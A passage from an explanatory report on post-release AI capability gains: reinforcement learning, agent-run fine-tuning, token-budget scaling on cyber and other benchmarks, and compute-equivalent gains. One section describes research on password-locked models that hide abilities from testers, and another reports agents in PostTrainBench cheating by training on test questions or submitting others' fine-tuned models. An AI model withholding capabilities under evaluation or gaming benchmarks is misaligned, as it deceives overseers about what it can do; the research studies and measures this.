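where η is the step size. With η = 1, the success rate rises from 5% to 6% after one update, 13% after four, 54% after nine and 95% after 17. Real training takes much smaller steps and changes many choices at once, so it needs far more updates. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves more generally that, under mild assumptions, GRPO ends with a higher success rate than the starting model's.

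A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails, because the average reward is zero and so is every advantage. If the model succeeds at a task 5% of the time, about a third of groups of eight attempts will contain at least one success. At a success rate of 0.1%, fewer than one group in a hundred will.

Even when a rare success occurs, an update based on it alone is noisy, because training also rewards the arbitrary things the model did in that attempt (*Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*, 2026). In a small simulation, *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) found that GRPO mainly strengthens correct answers that are already common and can make rare ones even rarer.

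### Yue and colleagues' experiment

Reinforcement learning clearly makes a model more likely to solve a problem on its first attempt, but it is less clear whether it lets the model solve problems it couldn't solve before. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after this training, giving both up to 1,024 attempts per problem. They reasoned that if training adds new abilities, the trained model should solve more problems than the original no matter how many attempts both get.

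The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, which was trained with GRPO on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a set of difficult mathematics questions. It was tested on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on the easier MATH500.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
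| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Training nearly tripled the model's success rate on Omni-MATH with a single attempt, but with 256 attempts per problem it solved fewer problems than before. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in other models and on programming and visual problems. They concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce and does not give it new ones.

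The lists of solved problems support this. Of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, a trained model solved 19 at least once, and its base model solved all of these and four more. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model had also solved 19 of them.

Training also did not make the model's first attempt as good as the best of many attempts by the original model. After 450 training steps, the model solved 28.3% of the Omni-MATH problems in a single attempt, while the original solved 69.1% within 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues tried six reinforcement learning methods, and this gap stayed above 40 percentage points with all of them.

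They also found that on Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, training reduced the number of problems that Qwen2.5-7B solved only 10% or 20% of the time. More problems had success rates near 100%, but more also had a rate of zero. Training therefore seems to have made some rare successes reliable and eliminated others.

Distillation gave a different result. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on solutions by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than the original, however many attempts each was given. Yue and colleagues took this as evidence that a stronger teacher can give a model new ways of reasoning.

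### The replies

One objection is that a model given hundreds of attempts can reach a right answer by luck, and a rare success that comes from luck can't be made reliable. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted a right answer as a success only if another language model also judged the reasoning correct. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model at up to 1,024 attempts.

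But lucky guesses cannot explain all of Yue and colleagues' results. They read the base model's solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 out of 25. They saw the same pattern in programming, where it is nearly impossible to pass all the tests by guessing.

Others have found that the result depends on the model and the task. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter base model caught up with its trained version on AIME as the number of attempts grew, but a 32-billion-parameter one did not.

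Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, suggest that whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities depends on the difficulty of the problems. They trained very small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. Reinforcement learning did not increase the number of these problems a model could solve within 128 attempts. It did increase the number of longer problems solved, provided that the training used problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could already solve occasionally. Zhang and colleagues argue that Yue and colleagues saw no new abilities because the models in that study had already been trained on so much mathematics and code.

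Models may also need examples of how skills fit together. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning taught a model to solve chains of three to five subproblems, but only if earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two. Without those examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could solve each subproblem separately. An earlier study by Yuan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning alone could teach models to combine skills, so the question is unsettled.

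Training on a stronger model's solutions can help a model solve problems that it would not learn to solve through reinforcement learning alone. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for problems that a model solved very rarely or not at all in 256 attempts. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to about 20 of these, then used reinforcement learning, and did this three times. Across five models, the share of test problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, compared with a fall of 0.5 points with reinforcement learning alone. This agrees with what Yue and colleagues found about distillation, and suggests that a few examples can be enough to expand the range of problems a model can solve.

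The broadest recent comparison mostly supports Yue and colleagues. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 published models with their originals, which already reasoned at length before answering. He divided the gains on physics and mathematics problems into three parts: finishing within the token budget, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems that the original model got wrong in all eight attempts. Most of the change came from finishing in time when budgets were tight, while the main gain was in accuracy when models had enough tokens. On physics, accuracy rose for all 16 models whose originals usually finished, by about 3 percentage points on average.

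Newly solved problems added at most 2.1 points on any of Yang's problem sets. Eight failures don't prove that a model can't solve a problem, so Yang checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, by rerunning the models or reading the solutions. The checks confirmed only 3.5% of these apparent gains.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar check on 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got right only after training. The original model could already solve all 29 within 64 attempts, with an average success rate of 23.5%. Much of the benefit of short training came from better formatting, though longer training modestly improved reasoning.

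Reinforcement learning mostly helps models succeed more often on familiar mathematics and programming problems that they could already sometimes solve. It can add new abilities in some conditions, but the clearest evidence comes from artificial tasks or from training that also used a teacher.

### Why the answer matters for rare successes

If reinforcement learning only strengthens what a model can already do, it could make the model reliable at tasks it now solves once in 20 or 100 attempts, but not at tasks it never solves.

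If training can also add abilities, repeated failure at a task is weaker evidence that a model will remain unable to do it. Training on slightly easier tasks might let the model solve it occasionally, and further training might then make it reliable. Zhang and colleagues recommend training on tasks that a model fails on a single attempt but solves when given many, then testing again to find the next set.

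On either view, a 5% success rate is a warning that the model may soon do much better, but it doesn't guarantee it. Yue and colleagues found that some rare successes disappear during training, and that the average success rate stays well below what the model can achieve when given many attempts.

### Recovering an ability that a model withholds

A model may be able to do a task but have learned not to show it. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) created such models by training them to imitate a strong model's answers when the prompt contained a password and a weak model's answers when it didn't. Anyone who tested one without the password would have underestimated it.

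The researchers then tried to recover the hidden ability without using the password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to bring it back completely, but fine-tuning was less reliable when good demonstrations were not available. This could be a serious problem if a model's hidden abilities exceed those of its testers, who could not write the demonstrations. Reinforcement learning often worked too, and it needs no demonstrations, but the model must still succeed occasionally.

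The experiment shows that a little training can be enough to bring out an ability already in the model's weights, but not that the same amount would teach it a new one.

### AI agents that fine-tune models

*PostTrainBench*, published in March 2026, tests how much an AI agent can improve another model by fine-tuning it. Each agent received a base model, a benchmark to improve on, internet access and ten hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip. The agent had to find or create the training data and choose the method itself. The test used four base models and seven benchmarks.

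The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, reached a weighted average of 23.2%, while the developers' own instruction-following versions of the same base models averaged 51.1%. Giving the base models worked examples, without the chat template, had produced 18.1%, more than most of the agents achieved. Results varied widely by benchmark. Opus 4.6 raised the average score on BFCL from 1.5% to 75.9%, but on AIME only from 1.7% to 5.0%.

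In a few cases, an agent's version of a model scored higher than the developer's. One agent raised the small model Gemma-3-4B to 89% on the BFCL benchmark, while Google's version scored 67%. Another raised SmolLM3-3B to 91%, compared with 84% for the official version. These agents could concentrate on a single benchmark, whereas the developers used far more computing power and wanted their models to be good at many things.

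The agents also sometimes cheated, for example by training on the test questions or submitting a model that someone else had already fine-tuned. Rank and colleagues used a language model to detect cheating and gave those runs the base model's score.

Newer agents would probably do better. Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9%, and Opus 4.5, released two months later, scored 17.1%. The benchmark also starts from base models, so it doesn't measure how much an agent could improve a finished model that already follows instructions.

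### Gains that stay on one task

Fine-tuning can greatly raise one score without making the model better at related work. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, tested seven published models that other teams had fine-tuned to repair bugs like those in SWE-bench. The models worked without a scaffold on new tasks from Django, a software project that supplies 46% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, and on LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming puzzles. The table shows the change from the original model in percentage points.

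| Fine-tuned model | SWE-bench Verified | Writing a function | Completing a function | Repairing a function | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| Skywork-SWE | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
| R2EGym-7B-Agent | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
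| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |

Every model had improved greatly on SWE-bench Verified, but 18 of the 28 other results were worse than before. The models usually got worse even at repairing a single function, although this resembles the work they had trained for. Two models sometimes failed to follow the instructions for the new tasks, which helps explain the largest losses. The others mostly used the right format but still did not improve consistently.

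Each model attempted each task only once, so many of the changes are small enough to be due to chance. Six of the seven models also became slightly better at writing functions, so the training may have carried over a little. But any gains outside SWE-bench were far smaller than the 13 to 33 points gained on SWE-bench itself.

Shibaev and colleagues got a similar result when they fine-tuned two models themselves, each time on 3,180 examples of a single kind of Django task. Training the smaller model on repairs raised its repair score from 17.8% to 41.0% and changed its other scores by less than 3 points. Training it to complete functions made it use one output format so rigidly that its score for writing functions fell from 52.9% to 19.8%.

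Such narrow gains may be all that matters to someone who needs the model for only one kind of task. But a fine-tuned model's benchmark score is weak evidence of how well it does other work, and the fine-tuning may have made it worse at that work.

### Who can fine-tune a model

When a model's weights are public, anyone with suitable hardware can fine-tune it with any data and method they like. When outsiders fine-tune a closed model through its developer's service, they can use only the methods the developer supports. Many users cannot fine-tune the best models at all, and Agrawal and colleagues give this as one reason to improve prompts instead.

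## Giving the same model more tokens and more attempts

Many users cannot fine-tune the best models, but anyone who pays for a model's output can let it work longer by giving it a larger token budget. This doesn't alter the weights and needn't alter the scaffold, but it counts as a post-release change because the model may perform better than it did when tested at launch.

Token budgets tend to grow after release because the price of tokens falls. *More compute, more capability*, an article from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that runs too expensive for most people at first can become affordable later. Some long runs are already cheap. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), attempts at cybersecurity tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

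Most of the tokens in such a run repeat earlier history. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) counted the tokens in 693 agent runs. Input made up 99% of the tokens, and about 95% of that input came from a cache of text the model had already processed, so only 6% of all tokens needed new computation.

### Longer runs and repeated answers

A larger token budget allows one long run (serial scaling) or several short, independent ones (parallel scaling). In a long run, the agent can build on its earlier work and correct its mistakes, but it may also keep pursuing a bad idea. Each independent attempt starts fresh, so the agent can't use what it found in the others.

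A long run outgrows the context window, so the scaffold has to compact the history. In the tests by McFadyen and colleagues, the scaffold did this when the context passed 130,000 tokens, replacing the model's earlier steps with a summary the model wrote. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the context reaches that size after 130 steps, by which point the model has read about 8.5 million tokens in total. A run of 10 million tokens would need one compaction, and a run of 50 million about five.

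Developers can also train a model to handle compaction. OpenAI, quoted in *ChatGPT 5.1 Codex Max*, described GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as its first model trained to work across several context windows this way. How well a model uses a large budget therefore depends partly on its training.

The scaffold can also let the model answer more than once. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions per run. After each one, a message invited the model to refine its answer or try something substantially different. To prevent endless loops, the scaffold stopped a run when another language model judged three consecutive submissions to be equivalent.

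### The AI Security Institute's experiment

In June 2026, McFadyen and colleagues published tests of up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with budgets of up to 100 million tokens. The main experiment ran six models, three generations each of Claude Opus and GPT-5, on five of the benchmarks. Each model had ten runs per task. In five runs, the scaffold reported whether each submission was correct, and in the other five it confirmed only that the answer had been saved. For the other two benchmarks, both on cybersecurity, the researchers reused earlier results from ten models on one and five on the other, with five runs per task and feedback on success.

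The table shows the average gain from raising each benchmark's usual budget to the largest one tested. Gains are in percentage points, except for HealthBench, which has its own scale.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget | Gain with feedback | Gain without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 15.5 | 8.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.9 | 11.4 |
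| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The gains on Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems.

The small gains on the two programming benchmarks are partly due to the generous starting budget. TerminalBench limits time instead of tokens, and 7.3 million tokens is equivalent to its longest limit, 3.3 hours. The median limit is 15 minutes. AISI found that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two benchmarks by about 25%. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens.

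On HealthBench, by contrast, every model levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. Nearly all the runs ended before using the full budget because the model kept repeating its answer. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the models may have lacked the medical knowledge, the grader may have been unable to detect further improvement, or the scaffold may not have suited the task. The models had no tools for this benchmark. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and help little when feedback is weak or absent.

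A larger token budget also helps little if the agent uses it on a poor strategy. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied agents that train other models. Extra tokens led to clear gains on school mathematics and simple programming, but on the AIME 2025 competition problems, about 14 million more tokens produced only one more correct answer, which could be chance. The agents had used the tokens to refine their original strategy when the task needed a different one.

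### Feedback that users may not have

Telling a model whether its answer is right helps considerably, but real users often can't do this. With feedback, repeated submissions on Humanity's Last Exam raised the success rate by 25.2 percentage points over the first submission, compared with 9.3 points without feedback. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback made no significant difference to whether a run eventually succeeded.

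Even the results without feedback are better than a user would get, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its submissions was right, while a user would have to choose one. When the researchers counted only the first or the last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. They didn't fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models kept their correct answers.

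Feedback is realistic where users can verify answers, as in some programming and mathematics. In AISI's cybersecurity tasks, the agent has to find a hidden piece of text called a flag, and someone breaking into a real system would usually also know when they had succeeded. The cybersecurity results therefore depend less on artificial help than the expert-question results do.

### One long run or ten short ones

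McFadyen and colleagues compared serial and parallel scaling by calculating what would happen if ten independent runs shared each benchmark's largest budget. The table shows the share of tasks solved at least once, averaged over the six models, and the total budget at which ten runs began to do better than one.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Ten runs do better from (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
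| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

A short run is useful only if it is long enough to finish the task, which takes few tokens for a written question but millions for a programming task. The advantage of ten short runs over one long run tended to be smaller for newer models. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did better with one long run.

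These figures assume that somebody can recognise the right answer among the ten. The HealthBench figure is also probably too high. The language model that graded the answers scored 17% of submissions at least 0.2 higher than two stronger judges did, and 18% at least 0.2 lower, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1. McFadyen and colleagues argue that such errors cancel out. They do cancel out in an average, but taking the best of ten runs favours scores that are too high.

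Long runs can also stop being good value. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, gave four agents up to 100 million tokens on 14 open-ended problems, such as packing shapes tightly or making a program faster. Each solution gets a score, so the agent can keep improving it. The researchers compared the agents with simple repetition. If all attempts are independent and equally promising, the best of n attempts beats the best of m others with probability n/(n + m), because the best of them all is equally likely to be any one. On the Elo scale, which comes from chess ratings, this is an advantage of

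400 log₁₀(n/m),

so ten times as many attempts always add 400 points.

At first, several of the agents gained more than 400 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, so building on earlier work was better than starting again. After the first few compactions, they gained no more than they would have by starting again repeatedly, and often less. Liu and colleagues suggest that an agent commits early to one approach and finds it increasingly hard to abandon. The best human contestants on similar problems kept improving for days.

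On one packing problem, the agent's advantage over repetition disappeared at about 38 million tokens, so the researchers predicted that three sessions would be the best use of 100 million tokens. Three sessions did beat one long session by 264 Elo points (winning about 82% of comparisons) and ten short ones by 355 (about 89%). The researchers had to measure the agent on that problem first to find the 38-million-token point, and the results for the wider set of problems did not predict it.

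A long run with feedback from the environment can solve more tasks than separate attempts. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) compared the two on 15 hard programming tasks using Sonnet 4. With 1,000 tokens per task, picking the best of several attempts solved 80.0%, while an agent that revised its code after feedback solved 57.8%. With 5,000 tokens, picking the best attempt solved 77.8%, while the agent solved 93.3%.

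### Cybersecurity tasks and time horizons

AISI's cybersecurity tests show the clearest gains from very large token budgets. In its March 2026 study with the security company Irregular, AISI found that about 8% of its tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. That would be about six tasks in a suite of 71, the size McFadyen and colleagues used. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain required twice as many additional tokens as the last.

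The effect was also large on simulated attacks against whole networks. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports gains of up to 59% from raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off. No model AISI tested completed The Last Ones, a 32-step simulation in this set, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

AISI has also estimated the best models' time horizons, meaning the length of cybersecurity task they complete 80% of the time, at different token budgets. The horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the larger budget, so among the best models of the past year, the horizon grew about 60% faster at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. At that ratio, a horizon that seemed to double every five months with the small budget would double about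 every three months with the large one.

The 14-hour figure is very uncertain because it is longer than any task AISI tested. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that the longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. It also reports that without the limit of 2.5 million tokens, the newest models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate their time horizons. AISI had kept the limit low partly for this reason and partly to compare models over time.

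In other tests, the effect of a larger token budget varied. Lyptus Research, as reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, estimated that GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% chance of completing 3.1-hour cybersecurity tasks with 2 million tokens, and 10.5-hour tasks with 10 million. But in METR's tests on mostly software tasks, quadrupling Opus 4.5's budget from 8 million tokens barely changed its time horizon, perhaps because 8 million was already enough.

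### Rare successes and new tasks

A larger budget can make an agent succeed more often on tasks it already solves sometimes, or let it solve tasks it never solved before. Let q be the chance that a run would succeed with unlimited tokens, and F(b) the share of those successes that come within a budget of b tokens. If the agent works in the same way whatever its budget, its success rate is

p(b) = q × F(b).

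Suppose an agent succeeds on a task 5% of the time with 2.5 million tokens. If it would succeed 90% of the time without a token limit, most of its failures come from running out of tokens, and a larger budget could make it reliable. If it would succeed only 10% of the time without a limit, half of its successes already come within 2.5 million tokens, and no budget will raise the rate above 10%. The score at launch is 5% in both cases, so a tester can only tell them apart by letting the failed runs continue.

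*Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* gives a small example of the first case. On two tasks where agents had to build a simulation, one run in eight succeeded with a limit of 115,000 output tokens, and all four runs succeeded with a limit of 230,000. The agent's instructions still stated the lower limit, so the gain came from the extra tokens and not from telling the agent about them. AISI saw a similar gain with GPT-5.5, which always solved five of the six longest cybersecurity tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and always solved all six without it.

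Large budgets did not make models fully reliable on The Last Ones, a new task. A later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

McFadyen and colleagues divided performance into reach, reliability and efficiency. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs, which excludes single lucky successes. Reliability is how often it solves the tasks within its reach. Efficiency is how many output tokens it needs to solve them. The table shows how much each measure differed between the oldest and newest models on tasks of average difficulty, with reach and reliability in percentage points.

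| Benchmark | Reach | Reliability | Tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63.1 | +60.5 | no clear change |
| Cybersecurity tasks | +48.8 | +21.8 | −75% |
| TerminalBench | +24.8 | +14.6 | −33% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +18.8 | +22.3 | no clear change |
| HealthBench | +9.7 | no clear change | −49% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +3.5 | +10.2 | −19% |

Newer models solved more tasks and, except on HealthBench, solved them more consistently. But because the table compares different models rather than different token budgets, it doesn't show how much of a single model's gain from extra tokens came from rare successes becoming reliable. Measuring this would require each task's success rate at a small and a large budget, with many runs at both. AISI acknowledged that its March study had too few runs to estimate true success rates precisely.

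Extra attempts, as opposed to longer ones, can help only on tasks the model sometimes solves. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

### A test cut short

A larger budget may just let the agent finish. A 12-hour task needs more tokens than a 10-minute one, so a fixed budget will stop the longest tasks first. If so, part of the "gain" from a larger budget comes from correcting a test that ended too early.

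*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found strong evidence of this in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a repaired version of the benchmark. More than half of all failed attempts had run out of time. With the standard time limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 percentage points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's own basic scaffold. With limits 32 times as long, most of the gap disappeared. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, it shrank from 30 points to 5. Codex had mostly made the models faster, and some of the scaffold gains in other studies with time limits may have the same cause. Some tasks remained unsolved even with the longest limit.

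Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, proposes comparing an agent's costs with what a human would charge for the same task. If an agent uses twice as many tokens on a task that takes a person twice as long, its cost relative to the human's hasn't changed. He reserves the term "inference scaling" for gains that require spending more relative to the human cost. Such gains are limited because hiring a person eventually becomes cheaper. Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 was not of this kind, but he illustrated the argument with invented data.

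AISI's measurements partly support him. Across 289 software and cybersecurity tasks, the fewest tokens any agent needed grew as human working time raised to a power of about 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) found a power of 0.64 for GPT-5.4 on mathematical programming puzzles, counting only puzzles it solved at least half the time. But the relationship is loose for individual tasks. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), 11.1% of programming tasks that experts expected to take over an hour used fewer tokens than the average task of under 15 minutes.

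Longer tasks do not seem to explain all of AISI's gain in time horizon. The token budget rose 20-fold, from 2.5 million to 50 million, while the horizon rose only sevenfold, so the limit per hour of human work rose from about 1.3 million tokens to 3.6 million. The agents may have used some of the extra tokens to succeed more reliably, or on less productive work. They were probably still cheaper than human experts. If an expert charges $100 an hour, a 14-hour task costs $1,400, while the most expensive 50-million-token run in AISI's March study cost less than $60.

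These calculations depend on how researchers measure performance at small budgets. They usually run an agent with a large budget and count any success that comes after the smaller budget would have run out as a failure. Greenblatt pointed out, in a discussion with the philosopher Toby Ord, that this may underestimate what the agent could do if it were set up for a small budget from the start. An agent with a large budget may leave essential work until late in the run. If so, the gain from a larger budget is smaller than it looks. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* found no significant difference when agents could see how many tokens they had left, but the comparison had only 40 runs.

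If a test cut runs short, a larger token budget closes an elicitation gap by letting the model show what it could already do. Once most runs have enough tokens to finish, raising the limit will add little, and fixing the remaining failures will take more attempts, a better scaffold or a different model.

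## How much training compute the gains are worth

Ten percentage points on a programming benchmark and ten on a mathematics benchmark aren't necessarily the same amount of progress, because points are easier to gain on some tests than on others. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted gains into a common unit, the extra training that would have brought the same improvement. Calculating their compute-equivalent gain (CEG) takes four steps:

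1. Measure the score p of a model trained with an amount of compute C, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the score p* of such a model with the enhancement.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute a model would need to score p* without the enhancement.
4. Divide one by the other: CEG = C′/C.

Compute here means the number of arithmetic operations in training. The developer should have balanced model size and training data so that no smaller amount of compute could have reached the same score.

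Suppose a model scores 40%, and each doubling of training compute adds 5 points. A new scaffold raises the score to 52%. Reaching 52% by training alone would take 12/5 = 2.4 doublings, so the scaffold is worth as much as multiplying training compute by 2^2.4, or about 5.3.

### Toolformer and the lower bound

The third step is the difficult one, because hardly anyone trains a second model just to find C′. Davidson and colleagues relied on published papers rather than their own experiments, looking for cases where a small model with an enhancement had beaten a larger one without it.

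Toolformer is a language model with 6.7 billion weights, fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. Its training took about 1.5 × 10²² operations. On tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates, it beat GPT-3, whose training took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, or 20 times as many. A model without tools would need more training compute than GPT-3 did to match Toolformer, so the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is above 20, but we can't tell from this comparison how far above.

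The bound depends heavily on which larger models the paper tested. On another group of questions, Toolformer beat a model trained with about 7 times as much compute, so the CEG is only known to be above 7. On translation, the CEG is about 1 because the tools brought no significant improvement, even though one of them was a translator.

Even the bound of 20 is not strict, because Toolformer and GPT-3 differed in more than compute and tool use. A model without tools but with better training data than GPT-3 might have matched Toolformer with less compute.

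If a paper reports how scores rise with training compute, we can estimate how much compute a gain is worth rather than only bound it. In one mathematics experiment, a new way of training a verifier added 8 points. With the old method, using a model with about 200 times the compute had added 20 points. If each doubling of compute adds the same number of points, the new method is equivalent to multiplying compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

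### The 2023 estimates

In estimates published in December 2023, Davidson and colleagues found that most of the enhancements they studied had a CEG above 5, and some were above 20. Fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% of what the original training cost. Running costs often stayed the same but sometimes rose a hundredfold or more. The table gives one example from each of their five categories.

| Category | Enhancement | Evidence | CEG | Running cost |
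|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | Beat GPT-3 on facts, mathematics and dates | above 20 | 1× |
| Prompting | Step-by-step reasoning | Helped Google's PaLM more on school mathematics than making it 9 times larger | about 9 | 10× |
| Scaffolding | LATS agent | GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 on short programming problems | above 10 | about 80× |
| Choice of solution | Verifier that picks the best of 100 answers | A small GPT-3 beat one 26 times larger on school mathematics | above 26 | 200× |
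| Data | Fine-tuning on the model's own checked solutions to coding puzzles | Helped a small model more than making it 22 times larger | above 22 | 1× |

LATS (Language Agent Tree Search) explores several possible actions at each point, tests the resulting code and uses the results to decide where to search next. Davidson and colleagues estimated the compute needed to run it by assuming five alternatives at each of eight levels, with two calls to the model for each. The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) for LATS depends on a common guess that GPT-4 took ten times as much training compute as GPT-3.5, since OpenAI has published neither figure.

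A CEG does not include running costs, which are high for LATS. Developers who follow the standard recipe split a tenfold increase in training compute about equally between a larger model and more data, so the model becomes about three times as large and each token costs about three times as much to produce. A user with millions of tasks would much rather pay three times as much per task for the larger model than 80 times as much for LATS. LATS makes more sense for a few difficult tasks, or for the many people who cannot train a larger model.

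### Problems with the estimates

Researchers tend to publish the tests on which their method does best, and Davidson and colleagues' procedure may add to this bias. When a benchmark offered several comparisons, they normally kept the one with the highest compute-equivalent gain. When scores are noisy and the models differ in other ways, the highest estimate is the most likely to be too high. Keeping it would be right if the estimates were exact lower bounds, because the highest lower bound is the most informative.

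Many of the models were also old, with a poor balance between size and training text. Google trained all sizes of PaLM on the same amount of text, which was too little for the largest. The largest model therefore scored lower than a better-balanced model could have with the same compute, and this inflated the estimated gain from step-by-step reasoning. Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with newer models that were probably better trained. On seven of eight sets of questions, the CEG was only 1.2 to 2. The eighth gave a meaningless 0.05 because the larger model did worse than the smaller one. The newer tests were also less mathematical, which explains some of the fall from 9.

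A very high CEG may mean only that extra training does little for a particular test. If each doubling of compute added half a point instead of 5, the 12-point gain in the first example would be worth about 17 million (2^24) times the compute, although the scaffold was no better. Something similar happened with Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google fine-tuned on scientific text. Combined with majority voting, the fine-tuning had an estimated CEG of 1.2 million on one set of mathematics problems and 6 on another. Davidson and colleagues considered some of these figures implausible. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* adds that a very large CEG can describe a training run that nobody could carry out, because there isn't enough text to train on.

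For some agents, C′ does not exist, because a bare language model cannot browse the web or operate laboratory equipment however much compute goes into training it. Davidson and colleagues therefore gave no CEG for many scaffolds and suggested comparing two agents instead.

Enhancements also tend to be narrower than extra training, which usually improves many abilities at once. Putting worked examples in the prompt had a CEG above 26 on one collection of language tests but about 2 on two others. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates that GPT-4 did about one standard deviation better than GPT-3.5 on human exams, such as the US law school entrance test. LATS let GPT-3.5 overtake GPT-4 on programming problems, but that is no reason to expect the same on a law exam.

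The CEG can also change with model size. Step-by-step reasoning usually helped larger models more, and small versions of Toolformer struggled to use their tools, so an estimate from a small model may be too low for a large one. It may also be too high if the large model already does well without help.

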